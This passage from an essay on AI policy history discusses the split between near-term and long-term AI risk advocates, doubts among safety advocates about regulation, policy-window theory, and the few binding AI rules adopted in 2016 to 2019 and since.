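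Competition explains the lack of binding rules on autonomous weapons much better than the lack of rules on other AI. The United States and Russia did not want to give up a military advantage. Competition is also consistent with Google's decision in 2025 to drop its weapons pledge. But countries that feared falling behind in AI sometimes regulated it anyway. China, for example, introduced binding rules on generative AI in 2023 while trying to catch up with the United States.

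### Present harms against future ones

By 2016 many people who worried about AI were arguing with one another. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, wrote in The New York Times that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from real problems such as discrimination. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, had compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum traces the dispute to different starting points. Many on the long-term side began with the ethical principle that every life counts equally. They reasoned that if far more people will live in the future than are alive now, even a small chance of losing that future outweighs most present harms. The other side began with existing technology, and many researchers also feared that speculating about advanced AI would damage their reputations. Baum found it ironic that the principle of counting everyone equally,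 which is a reason to oppose racial bias in sentencing software, also led some people to rank such bias below long-term risks.

The dispute may have made both sides less effective. Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that policymakers could come to see a divided community as interest groups competing for attention. Charlotte Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI.

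Discussions of AI safety drew on the history of other technologies. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who later questioned Nick Bostrom's assumptions about AI, quarrelled publicly with the chemist Richard Smalley over nanotechnology. The dispute left the public with a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on practical goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

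Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, as countries did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This suits urgent problems where the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon. For example, both sides could support limits on software that secretly steers people's behaviour, one to protect people from companies that profit from surveillance and the other to stop a future regime from making its values permanent.

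Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal has weaknesses. An agreement may collapse when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out the limits of what it covers. A quick deal may also cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. The worst result would be one more vague principle, so they want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

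It is hard to find a rule that governments would have passed if people with near-term and long-term concerns had been friendlier, and Stix and Maas admit that the effect of such divisions was still difficult to judge. In their own example of cooperation, the campaign on autonomous weapons, the two groups worked together for years but had no treaty by 2020.

The disagreement continues in a milder form, with more room for practical agreement than Crawford's position left in 2016. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the attention superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need urgent governance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends spending most time and energy on more urgent risks,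 but expects measures to protect human safety to become necessary as systems approach human intelligence.

### Advocates who doubted regulation

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI did not ask for laws. Seth Baum explained one reason in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), which distinguished extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build safe systems.

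He argued that the success of an extrinsic measure depends on how people react to it. Most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against censorship. If AI researchers resented a regulation, they might look for ways around it.

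Everitt and colleagues list several of his alternatives:

- create groups and conferences in which working on safe AI is normal and respected;
- involve carmakers and the military, which want safe systems and have money that researchers need;
- stop describing general AI as a race, since the likely result of rushing is an unsafe system and not a winner;
- get researchers to state publicly that they care about safety, then remind them when they act otherwise.

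Baum relied on examples from other fields, such as environmental protection, because there was little research on motivating AI developers. The later evidence is mixed. In McNamara's experiment, reading a code of ethics had no observable effect on software developers. Google's employees forced the company to give up a military contract, but their influence faded within a few years. Even a developer who wants to be careful can still lose to a careless competitor unless a rule binds both.

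Doubts about law were common, but not universal, among people concerned with long-term safety. Baum did not oppose all regulation, but he wanted its designers to consider how researchers would respond. Other advocates called for regulation, including two scholars who proposed a global regulatory body in 2018.

The policy notes of 2019 show that a practical list for governments was already possible. The author adapted it from safety practice in civil nuclear power and added corrections when posting it in December 2022.

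| Proposal in 2019 | Author's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Set up an independent, expert regulator | Still strongly in favour, if governments can do it well |
| Officially recognise extreme risks from AI and make someone responsible | Explicit recognition is unnecessary, but rules for present risks must still work if extreme risks appear |
| Fund research on AI safety and ethics | Very cautious, because the money might speed up AI capabilities |
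| Record and share cases of AI behaving unexpectedly | Useful, but not a priority |
| Consider security clearances for staff at laboratories such as DeepMind | Very cautious and unsure |

The correction on research funding matters because governments had found funding the easiest measure to adopt. A grant for reliable AI can also speed up AI development by making AI more useful. The author still supported a regulator, which counts against the idea that safety advocates gave up on law as they learned more.

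*Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety* was still an unpublished draft before 2020, so its list of policies could have had little influence then. Even its author doubted whether a government should yet recognise extreme AI risks, because experts did not agree about them, and therefore asked academics to build or demonstrate a consensus first.

Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes a different argument, that the warnings themselves backfired. It claims that safety advocates inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful. Elon Musk both warned about AI and helped found OpenAI, which gives this claim some support. But the criticism applies to publicity, and it gives no reason to think that an early law would have made things worse.

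### Was there ever a window?

Perry and Uuk apply a theory from political science in which a policy reaches the agenda only when three conditions coincide. People must find a problem intolerable and believe the government can do something about it, a workable proposal must be ready, and the political mood must be favourable. An advocate with access to officials then has a short time to connect the three.

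Before 2020, general AI met none of these conditions well. AlphaGo's victory drew a great deal of attention to what AI could do, not to anyone it had harmed. In one survey, 82 per cent of Americans said AI and robots needed careful management, yet Perry and Uuk thought few people had a reason to organise around a danger so remote and abstract. Proposals specific enough to enact were rare. The timing was also poor in the United States, where the White House published its report three months before the administration left office.

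Congress did have a chance to legislate on driverless cars. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017, and the following March a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. Her death drew attention to the risks, but legislators still did not agree on what to do, and the Senate's version of the bill lapsed at the end of 2018.

The type of policy also affected whether governments adopted it. Perry and Uuk use a classification by the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who argued that each type of policy creates its own politics. A research grant benefits a specific group, and hardly anyone notices the cost. Businesses have strong reasons to resist regulations that restrict them, while most of the public takes little notice. This fits the record well, since governments readily funded research and created advisory bodies but seldom restricted developers.

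Theories of this kind explain the past more easily than they predict the future, because anyone can say afterwards that a policy window must have been open or closed. Perry and Uuk acknowledge that critics do not regard their model of policymaking in stages as a causal theory. Later events gave more support to their practical advice. They suggested that people concerned about existential risk could first work on nearer-term problems to gain officials' trust. British researchers who had briefed the government since 2016 were well placed to help when it wanted an AI safety institute in 2023.

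### Where binding rules did appear

A few governments did adopt binding rules between 2016 and 2019, some of them after public controversy. Stix and Maas give two American examples, a California law on bots and an Illinois law on job interviews.

| Rule | Who had to comply | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, 2016 | Organisations that automate important decisions about people | A similar provision from 1995 |
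| Britain's law on automated vehicles, 2018 | Mainly motor insurers | Compulsory motor insurance and cars in road tests |
| California's bot law, 2018 | Anyone using a disguised bot to sell something or influence a vote | Automated accounts on social media |
| Canada's directive, 2019 | Federal departments | Software that helped to make official decisions |
| Illinois's video interview law, 2019 | Employers using AI to assess applicants | Commercial hiring software |

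All five rules dealt with systems that people were using or testing, so it did not matter when general AI would arrive. Legislators also got around the Collingridge dilemma by regulating an act, such as hiding that a bot is a bot, or by extending an older law. Neither approach required them to predict how the technology would develop.

Industry influence as an explanation fits these cases fairly well. Canada's directive did not bind companies, and California's legislators removed duties on online platforms before passing the bot law. None of the five rules limited how capable a system a company could build, which also makes them a weak test of the argument that competition discouraged regulation. Britain and California both wanted to lead in AI, but these rules did little to slow their developers.

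The dispute between near-term and long-term camps explains little here, since governments could regulate AI in job interviews without settling it. Uber's human checks on dismissals give some support to Baum's warning about evasion, because they are what one would expect from a reluctant company trying to get around Article 22 of the GDPR. But a Dutch court found the checks merely symbolic, so in that case enforcement worked even without good motives.

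The rules on general-purpose models distinguish these explanations more clearly. After ChatGPT's release, legislators in Brussels and Washington had the same reasons to doubt that advanced AI was a distant concern. The EU adopted binding duties within two years, while Congress still had not done so by December 2026. Neither the earlier forecast that advanced AI was far off nor the pacing problem explains that difference. Competition and industry resistance explain more of it. Most of the companies building the strongest models are American, so Congress would have to restrict domestic companies, while the EU was mainly regulating foreign ones.
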